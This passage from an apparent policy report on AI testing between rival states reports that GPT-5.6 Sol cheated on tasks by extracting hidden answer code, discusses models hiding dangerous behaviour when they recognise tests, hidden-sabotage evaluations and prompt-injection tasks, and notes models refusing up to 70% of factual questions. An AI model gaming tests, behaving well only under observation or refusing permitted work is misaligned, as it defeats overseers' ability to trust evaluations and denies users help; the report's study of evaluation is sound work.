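Extra attempts can raise a test's detection rate above the 20% threshold. If a dangerous model succeeds on one attempt in ten, testers detect the danger 19% of the time with two attempts and 27% of the time with three. If the false alarm rate stays at 10%, the third attempt raises the test's value from zero to 0.21.

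The last column shows that states with a binding agreement would need a better test. They deploy only if p is below 0.05, so a test is useful to them only if the absence of an alarm lowers p below that threshold. At a detection rate of 60%, the expected p without an alarm is still 0.057, and they would need a detection rate above 70%. A mediocre test can still stop two racing states from making their worst mistake.

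Testers can also raise the detection rate by lowering the score that counts as an alarm, but this causes more false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which is about people checking the work of AI systems, describes this trade-off with a standard model from signal detection theory. It recommends recording false alarms as well as misses, since a checker who rejects everything would otherwise appear to have perfect detection.

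In that model, a test with 60% detection and 10% false alarms could also run at 90% detection and 40% false alarms. The two states would do better with this second setting, which is worth 0.69, because a missed danger harms them three times as much as a false alarm. But at 94% detection and 50% false alarms, the test would be worth nothing, because the expected p after an alarm would fall just below 0.10 and both states would ignore the alarm.

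### Where measurement runs out

The best-known measure of how well models work on their own is METR's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model can keep running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Two models above that level may therefore differ greatly without the test showing it.

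In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
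| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of existing models. This is a reasonable judgement, but it would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend, and governments would most need a warning about such a model.

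METR also relied on the trend when its measurements were better. It estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. It judged the model a low-risk improvement partly because this estimate was in line with the trend, and partly because it saw no important change in how the model was built or trained.

A direct experiment can replace some of this judgement, but it is slow and may not settle the question. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading AI models with their safety filters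 off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI's effect could therefore have been anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. With so few successes, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate.

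Other results from the trial suggest that AI gave modest help. A larger share of the AI group reached each of the 22 stages except one. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the interval (0.74 to 2.62) still included no effect. Models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, so the trial also shows that high benchmark scores do not necessarily mean much practical help. But it covers only models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

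A further difficulty with tests of behaviour is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show how much this could matter. Suppose a coding model has a 50% chance of having harmful aims and, if it does, inserts a security flaw in 1% of its tasks, whether or not it is being tested. After 1,000 tests without a flaw, the probability that it has harmful aims falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a model with harmful aims can tell tests from real use and behaves well only in tests, the 1,000 clean results are no evidence of how the model will behave after release.

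Realistic tests are still useful. In the simplest version of Kovařík and colleagues' model, an AI that can't tell tests from real use and is choosing how often to misbehave does best by inserting a flaw in about one task in a thousand. The tests would catch it 63% of the time. If they missed it, it would insert about ten flaws in 10,000 real tasks, compared with 100 at the 1% rate. The researchers also find that more tests make no difference if real use contains clear signs that no test can imitate, because the AI can behave well until it sees one.

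A test detects fewer dangerous models if some of them recognise it and hide the danger. In the two-state example, if half of all dangerous models do this, the detection rate falls from 60% to 30%, and the value of the test falls from 0.51 to 0.24. It is uncertain how common this is in practice. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. METR found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, so good behaviour in a test would be ambiguous evidence.

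A result can also go out of date after release, as users find better ways to prompt the model, give it new tools or let it work for longer. In the simulated network attack, increasing the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model which never succeeds at 100 million tokens might succeed with more. If the developer has published the weights, others can also retrain the model. Testing before release does not address harm from the developer's earlier internal use of the model.

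### When test results changed a release

Tests can still be useful for decisions despite these limits. In the two-state example, the states only need to know whether the expected risk is above or below a cutoff. A test with a 60% detection rate keeps them from deploying most of the time when p is 0.14, even though they never learn the true value of p.

METR couldn't reliably measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's assessments still affected how it released the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company classed all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and then adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. This is OpenAI's own account, and it can't show what the company would have done without the assessments. Anthropic's decision that spring to keep Mythos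 Preview from general release is stronger evidence that assessments affect releases, because a company gives up more by holding back a finished product than by adding safeguards.

Both companies were deciding about their own models, and OpenAI responded to the danger by releasing its models with more safeguards. Safeguards might not be enough between rival states. If they cut p from 0.14 to 0.07, the two states would go from holding back to deploying, and each would end up with −0.4 instead of 0. Both would gain only if the safeguards brought p below 0.05.

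Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for stricter safeguards that does not depend on their estimates of harm. It applies once a model's success rate in the simulated network attack is distinguishable from zero, with the number of attempts, the software around the model and the token limit fixed in advance. To avoid relying on a single lucky run, they require the lower end of the statistical interval to be above zero, but with the method they chose, one success is enough to meet this condition. The trigger is still simple to check, though ten attempts can easily miss a model that succeeds only occasionally.

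### Do experts who see the same results agree?

People who start with different views can interpret the same evidence correctly and still disagree. In the biology trial, for example, one government could stress that AI produced no significant improvement, while another could stress that the trial did not rule out a 2.6-fold increase.

Suppose State 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that p is 0.14 rather than 0.02, and State 2 thinks there is a 10% chance. They agree that the test has a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

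| | State 1: chance of high danger | State 1: expected p | State 2: chance of high danger | State 2: expected p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| After one alarm | 0.86 | 0.123 | 0.40 | 0.068 |
| After two independent alarms | 0.97 | 0.137 | 0.80 | 0.116 |

Before the test, both states would deploy. After one alarm, State 1 holds back but State 2 still deploys, and their estimates of p move slightly further apart. Both hold back only after a second alarm. That alarm has to be independent of the first, because a second test with the same tasks could repeat the same mistake. Different testers may also get different results from the same model.

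There is little direct evidence on whether human experts' risk estimates converge when they see the same evaluation results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, reports that groups of human experts have given diverging estimates of AI-related cyber risks. Experts who understand both AI and the field in question are rare. Even in cybersecurity, only one of the nine attack scenarios that Anterola and colleagues reviewed had estimates by human experts of how much AI would help an attacker. The workshop did not give different groups the same evaluation results and compare their estimates before and after, which would be a proper test of convergence.

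Unlike weather forecasters, who learn from frequent feedback, people who estimate catastrophic AI risk have no outcomes to check their estimates against. Jackson and colleagues suggest instead testing whether a conclusion holds when the assumptions change, and comparing several risk models. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection.

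Risk models that give different estimates of the damage may still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. This could help two governments choose safeguards or decide which AI models to examine more closely. It is less useful for an agreement to withhold AI models from release, because that decision depends on the size of the risk. Two governments might agree that one AI model is more dangerous than another and still disagree about whether either is too dangerous to release.

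## Whether different testers get the same result

Two governments that test the same AI model may get different results, even before they disagree about what those results mean for risk. In the two-state model, conflicting results can lead two states that began with identical beliefs to hold different ones.

Suppose again that p is either 0.02 or 0.14 with equal probability, and that each state runs its own independent test with a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. State 1 gets an alarm and State 2 doesn't. If each trusts only its own test, State 1 holds back and State 2 deploys. If they pooled the results, both would expect p to be 0.107 and hold back.

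Results would conflict in this way 33% of the time, even though the tests are equally good and nobody lies or makes a mistake. Differences in method make conflicts more common. They also make pooling harder, because State 2 can blame the alarm on State 1's choice of tasks or scoring.

### Three exercises among allies

The best evidence on how far government testers agree comes from a network of institutes that first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom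 and the United States. They have published three joint exercises.

| Published | Participants | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | School mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | All members except the United States, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
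| July 2025 | The same nine members, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom | Agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, and hacking |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the participants in the second exercise. The United States contributed to the third exercise only indirectly, because the testers used CAISI's version of one set of hacking tasks.

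The institutes used these exercises to test methods, mostly with public benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), rather than to decide whether a model was safe to release. In 2026 the network turned to written guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's July meeting in Seoul, mentions no fourth exercise.

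### Software errors and unequal effort

In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. The percentage scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| | Mathematics, before debugging | Mathematics, after debugging | Reading comprehension |
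| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

All three teams gave the model eight worked examples before each mathematics problem and asked it to reason step by step, but its measured error rate was at first 10.1% in Singapore and 3.6% in the United States. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers in different ways. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

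The gap was larger on the reading test, and there was no error to correct. Some of the test's questions had no answer in the text, so it also measured whether the model would make one up. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, with reported margins of error of only 0.3 and 0.4 points. The teams had deliberately prompted the model differently. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions.

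This difference comes from elicitation. The British score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, and the American score is closer to what a skilled and persistent user would get. A government worried about expert attackers needs the American score. The network's solution was to report how scores varied with the prompting strategy instead of picking one.

### Tasks, settings and chance

The 2025 exercise tested agents, meaning AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. In the hacking part, testers from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia ran two models, anonymised as E and F, on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and the easier InterCode (79 tasks). They began with the same settings and ten attempts per task. Each institute then changed some settings to see the effect.

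*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success. Model F succeeded in more than half of its InterCode attempts with a budget of 125,000 tokens. On Cybench, both models had success rates at or below roughly 5%, even with 150,000 tokens. If one government used InterCode and another used Cybench, they could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same model's hacking ability.

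Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. A likely reason for the tool result is that the agents could do much of the same work either by running Python programs or by typing commands.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected one model but not the other. In the full report, Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures made Model E less successful, but UK AISI's summary of the same work, *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F instead. The full report is probably right, because it also explains why only Model E was affected: Model F had other settings that limited unlikely outputs, and Model E did not. The mix-up shows that a mistake can enter a published comparison even when the testers are cooperating.

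Results also varied by chance. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. Two testers who tried each task once would therefore get different results on many tasks, even with identical equipment. Scores for a whole benchmark vary less. Their uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. UK AISI thinks more capable models would probably have worked around them. A tester who repaired the faults first might still report a higher score than one who didn't.

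In the 2025 results, doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million added almost no successes. But in the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues used, newer models kept improving as the limit rose to 100 million. A protocol that fixed the limit at 2.5 million because of the 2025 results could therefore miss much of what a newer model can do.

The exercise doesn't show how much the choice of institute alone affects the results. The best-fitting statistical model has terms for the task, the AI model and the settings, but not for who ran the test.

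### What counts as a failure

The other part of the 2025 exercise used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent could do harm through carelessness, for example when it had to publish a list of posts and one of them contained a password. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other participants translated tasks and judged results, so this part of the exercise didn't compare independent tests.

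Model A behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and Model B in 23%. The rate varied by language, from 33% to 57% for Model A and from 14% to 35% for Model B. It's unclear how much of this variation is real, because each model had only one run per language and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Translation also caused errors. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the agent's tool, the tool could fail.

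The definition of failure also affected the scores. In the tasks that could go wrong through carelessness, an agent failed if it caused harm, refused to help or couldn't operate the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended because the agent couldn't carry them out. A government interested only in harmful behaviour would leave these cases out and get a different score from the same transcripts.

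Human annotators decided the official scores, and two AI models, C and D, also judged each transcript. According to UK AISI, Model C disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases on average and Model D in about 28%. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter. Sometimes an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task.

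The human annotators sometimes disagreed with each other too, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In doubtful cases, some chose pass or fail while others marked the case as impossible to judge. The published disagreement rates compare AI judges with people, but it would be more useful for two governments to know how often one country's annotators disagreed with another's about the same transcript.

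Governments can also disagree earlier, when they decide which risks to test for. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that testers may reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different risk classifications, benchmarks or adversarial tests. It sorts risks into five groups: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on society, and catastrophic risks. A test of hacking ability would tell a government little about the integrity of information or effects on society, which are closer to the concerns behind China's compulsory content tests.

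The writing group came from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the World Internet Conference and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing institute, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Other contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Tsinghua University and European organisations such as SaferAI and the British Standards Institution. The report does not represent the position of any country or institution.

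### Common protocols and their limits

The most obvious remedy is a common protocol. In July 2026, the network completed its first guidance document for organisations that test other people's models. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's capabilities, and keep logs. Following such guidance in 2024 would probably have prevented most of the gap in the mathematics scores.

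A protocol can't simply require the same settings for every model, because a temperature that suits one model may make another perform worse. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few tasks first and choosing the best for each model, but two testers who do this may choose different settings. As a compromise, each tester could report one score with fixed settings, for comparison, and another after a fixed amount of work to improve the result.

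The protocol also has to require enough attempts. Suppose two states treat a model as dangerous if it takes over a practice network in more than half of its attempts, and a model's true success rate is 60%. If each state runs ten attempts, they will reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. With a hundred attempts each, this falls to about 5%.

Testers can agree and still be wrong. If all three teams in the pilot had used Singapore's original software, they might all have reported about 90% in mathematics, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the error. States would therefore do better to share a core set of tasks and methods for comparison and also keep some tests of their own.

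Sharing software is an easy way to remove accidental differences between testers. The network has used Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, two programs for running evaluations. Sharing is riskier for rivals than for allies, because one rival could hide a backdoor in software they built together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses this danger. Public code that each side can inspect and run on its own machines would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

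Blind replication would be a stronger check. Each team would register its methods in advance and test the model without seeing the others' results, and all the teams would reveal their scores at the same time. The network's exercises didn't work this way. In the pilot, the teams met every week during testing, though they later discussed registering methods in advance as an improvement. Blinding helps because testers who already know the scores are likely to look for errors mainly in the one that stands out, and may miss an error that several teams share. Repeated blind trials would also show how often competent testers disagree, so a government would know how much weight to give a single conflicting result.

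Reporting standards are cheaper and would help outsiders find the cause of a disagreement. A useful report would state the exact model version, the prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts, and how the testers handled broken tasks. But Canada's institute, which supports as much transparency as possible, would withhold sensitive details such as test questions about biological or cyber weapons and successful ways around safeguards. A rival government would need those details to repeat the most important tests.

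### Allied access since 2024

The United States and Britain have gone further than the network by jointly testing models before release. In August 2024 the American institute gained access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic and planned to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback to the companies (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The two institutes then tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in December, OpenAI's o1.

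Two years later, the British institute briefly risked losing early access to American models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

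In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access after all. When Bloomberg asked how durable this was, he said a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

If a close ally's access can depend on a request from the White House, a rival could hardly count on being given access. Results are also harder to compare when countries test a model one after the other. If the developer fixes problems after the American test, the British institute will be testing a different version, so a better British result won't show that the American testers were wrong.

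### Would it work between rivals?

China does not belong to the network, and it is unclear whether its government would want to join or follow the network's guidance. The American government partly sees the network as a tool of competition. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), one stated aim of American participation is to "counter authoritarian influence".

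There may be less disagreement about the technical work. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only later explore whether to accept one another's results. Bucknall and colleagues, most of them at Western institutions, also conclude that shared protocols may be a suitable area for cooperation between rivals. Neither publication tests this, but both are consistent with Bessent's November proposal to exchange testing practices.

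The pilot shows that allies can explain a disagreement within weeks if they share their code, logs and transcripts. They tested a public model on questions with known answers, and no government had anything to lose from a high or low score. A test of an unreleased model's hacking ability would differ in all these respects. If Chinese and American testers disagreed about such a model, each side might refuse to share the logs that could explain why, or suspect that the other had chosen its methods to get the result it wanted.

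An American and a Chinese institute could start by repeating the 2024 pilot with an open-weight model and public questions. Neither would have to reveal a secret model or a sensitive test, and they would learn whether they can resolve a disagreement when little is at stake.

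## Why a rival would believe the result

When two governments test the same open-weight model, each can check the other's results. With an unreleased model, usually only one side has the result, and the other has to decide whether to believe it. That decision depends on what the reporting side stands to gain. Even if both sides believe a result, it may not stop them from deploying.

### Reasons to mislead

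In the two-state model, State 1 gains 10p whenever State 2 holds back, whether p is 0.02 or 0.14. State 1 therefore wants State 2 to think the danger is high, whatever State 1's own tests show. A country in the lead has a further reason to exaggerate the danger, because a general slowdown could preserve its lead.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argued that the leading American laboratories' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead and let them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Beijing has similar grounds for suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that called for slowing frontier development, blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian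 Express that Beijing would probably judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety.

A developer that wants to release a model has the opposite motive, because understating the danger may help it avoid a delay or expensive safeguards. But it also wants customers to think the model is capable, and many tests of capability are also tests of danger, so it may have reasons to push a score either up or down.

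### When words are enough

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much an informed party can convey this way to someone whose interests differ from its own.

Suppose the danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants a level of caution equal to the danger, but the sender always wants 0.1 more. The receiver can't trust a precise report, because a sender who found 0.5 would say 0.6. The sender can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The receiver then chooses the middle of that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who found exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so senders on either side of 0.3 have no reason to lie. If the sender wants at least 0.25 more caution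 than the receiver, it can't credibly convey anything.

Unverifiable claims also fail to convince a rival in the two-state model. Suppose only State 1 knows whether p is 0.02 or 0.14. It would report high danger in either case, so State 2 would learn nothing from the report, continue to expect 0.08 and deploy.

A government's statements are more informative when both sides want the same response to them. Zhao suggests that the United States and China start with incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents, and misuse by cyber attackers or other non-state actors. If one government warns that terrorists are using a model, the other has little reason to suspect a trick. According to the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), the unofficial American-Chinese AI talks that Brookings helps run have lasted because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

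A state can also make its warning credible by holding back first. Suppose State 2 sees what State 1 does before choosing, and takes holding back as a sign that p is 0.14. If p is actually 0.02, State 1 gets 0.6 if both deploy but 0 if it holds back, because State 2 then holds back too. State 1 therefore has no reason to give a false warning. If p is 0.14, State 1 gets 0 by holding back, instead of −1.8 if both deploy.

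This only works if a state loses something substantial by holding back. If State 1 could pause until State 2 had committed to holding back, and then deploy alone at p = 0.02, its payoff would be 0.8 minus the loss from the delay. Faking restraint would be worthwhile if that loss were less than 0.2. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release was a signal that required a fair sacrifice, but a rival could still wonder how much Anthropic gained by using the model internally.

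### When the result can be proved

In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) each studied a sender who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. They found that the receiver can learn everything even though nobody forces the sender to disclose.

Suppose models have five equally likely levels of danger, from 1 (safest) to 5, and every developer wants its model to look safe. If all developers were silent, outsiders would assume the average level, 3. Developers at levels 1 and 2 would therefore publish their results. Silence would then suggest an average of 4, so the developer at level 3 would publish too, and after that the one at level 4. Outsiders would then know that any developer still silent had a level 5 model.

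Proof has a similar effect on the two states. If p is 0.14, State 1 shows State 2 the evidence and both hold back. If State 1 shows nothing, State 2 concludes that p is 0.02 and both deploy. Each state gets 0.3 on average, the same as with a perfect public test.

This reasoning fails if the receiver doesn't know whether a result exists, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose a government blocks a release if it expects p to be above 0.10. A developer may have tested its model and found p to be 0.02 or 0.14, with equal probability, and it publishes the result only if p is 0.02. If the government knows the developer has tested, it takes silence to mean 0.14 and blocks the release. But if it thinks the chance that the developer has tested is only 20%, silence raises its estimate of p only from 0.08 to 0.087, and the release goes ahead. Silence leads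 to a block only if the government thinks the chance that the developer has tested is above 50%.

A developer benefits when outsiders can't tell whether it has run a test. It can also run ten tests and publish the three best results. Compulsory testing would remove much of this advantage, and so would a rule that developers register each test before running it.

The receiver also has to know which way the sender wants to mislead it. Silence from State 1 suggests that the danger is low if State 1 wants its rival to stop, while silence from a company that wants to release a model suggests that the danger is high. A foreign government that hears nothing about an American model may not know whether the US government or the company decided to keep quiet.

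### Believing that the other side believes

In the basic two-state model, a state that is convinced that p is 0.14 holds back whatever its rival does. This changes if holding back alone is costly. Suppose a state that holds back while the other deploys suffers an extra loss c = 1, perhaps because it becomes more vulnerable to military pressure. Unlike the prize w in the earlier example, this loss is not also a gain for the state that deploys. At p = 0.14 the payoffs are as follows, with State 1's first:

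| | State 2 holds back | State 2 deploys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 holds back | 0, 0 | −2.4, −0.4 |
| State 1 deploys | −0.4, −2.4 | −1.8, −1.8 |

This is an assurance problem. If State 1 thinks State 2 will deploy with probability q, its expected payoffs are:

- from holding back: −2.4q
- from deploying: −0.4(1 − q) − 1.8q = −0.4 − 1.4q

Holding back is better only if q is below 40%.

A state that doesn't believe the result still expects p to be 0.08, and deploys. State 1 therefore holds back only if it is more than 60% sure that State 2 believes the result. If it is only 50% sure, it deploys, even if both states are convinced that p is 0.14.

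State 1 must also think that State 2 trusts the result. Suppose both states are convinced, and State 1 is 90% sure that State 2 is. But State 1 also thinks that State 2 sees only a 50% chance that State 1 is convinced. State 1 then expects State 2 to deploy out of caution, so it deploys too. Each state gets a payoff of −1.8, although both believed the evidence and would have preferred to hold back.

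If the two governments received separate confidential briefings, neither would know how the other had reacted. A joint test followed by a joint statement would reduce this problem, because each side would see the other accept the result. Joint testing has this advantage even when one side's own test would be just as accurate.

A promise to hold back doesn't solve the problem by itself. If State 1 deploys, it gets −0.4 when State 2 holds back and −1.8 when State 2 also deploys. State 1 would therefore promise restraint to get State 2 to hold back, even if State 1 planned to deploy. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

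A state needs less trust in its rival when the danger is greater. With c = 1, it holds back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will deploy is below 10p − 1. At p = 0.12, it must be more than 80% sure that the rival will hold back, but at p = 0.16 it need only be more than 40% sure. Above p = 0.20, it holds back whatever it expects the rival to do.

### Rival developers testing each other

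In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other could test the underlying models. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

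Anthropic mainly used a version of its own model, Claude, to play users and try to draw out harmful behaviour. Its misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored them, usually without being told which model it was judging.

Anthropic found no severe misalignment, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with drug production or planning terrorist attacks, sometimes after a simple request. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of the tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

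Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is especially credible because it favoured a competitor. OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had found areas where its own models needed to improve. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. However, all the models were already public, so neither company could stop the other from releasing one. They therefore had less reason to mislead than two states would have if a result could stop a deployment.

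The exercise also showed how a rival's test can be unfair by accident. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 clearly misused tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In a test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the testing software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. A hostile tester could make a model look less capable in the same way and call the flaw a technical limitation.

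Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

The companies later came close to a more formal arrangement, The Information reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described continuing negotiations over a legally binding contract under which each company would test the other's commercial models and agree not to keep the data. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* also described the negotiations as continuing. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the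 deal for unknown reasons. The Information's headline fits Ehsan's account better.

Ehsan speculates that the companies may have feared revealing their weaknesses, letting a competitor copy their models' abilities, or creating legal liability. Elon Musk has said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Liability would make a warning harder to ignore, but it would also give a company's lawyers a reason to advise against seeking one.

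Competition law could be another obstacle. InfoCom reported that some lawyers warn coordination between the largest laboratories could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei has asked the US government to consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, thinks the companies don't need one.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American government's testing body, has evaluated several Chinese models without their developers' help. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, on nine benchmarks in five fields. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains that it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check its own setup. Some of the results, compared with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, were:

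| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

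Both sets of scores could be accurate. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI states that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. This commitment addresses selective disclosure only for readers who trust CAISI's account of it.

PortBench, on which DeepSeek did much worse than Opus, is also not public, so neither DeepSeek nor a Chinese institute can repeat the test. A tester could partly solve this by publishing the tasks after each evaluation and writing new ones for the next, though publishing tasks about biological weapons would be unsafe.

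Some Western observers were also sceptical. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It cited an independent index in which the gap between American and Chinese models had stayed roughly constant, whereas CAISI's results showed it widening.

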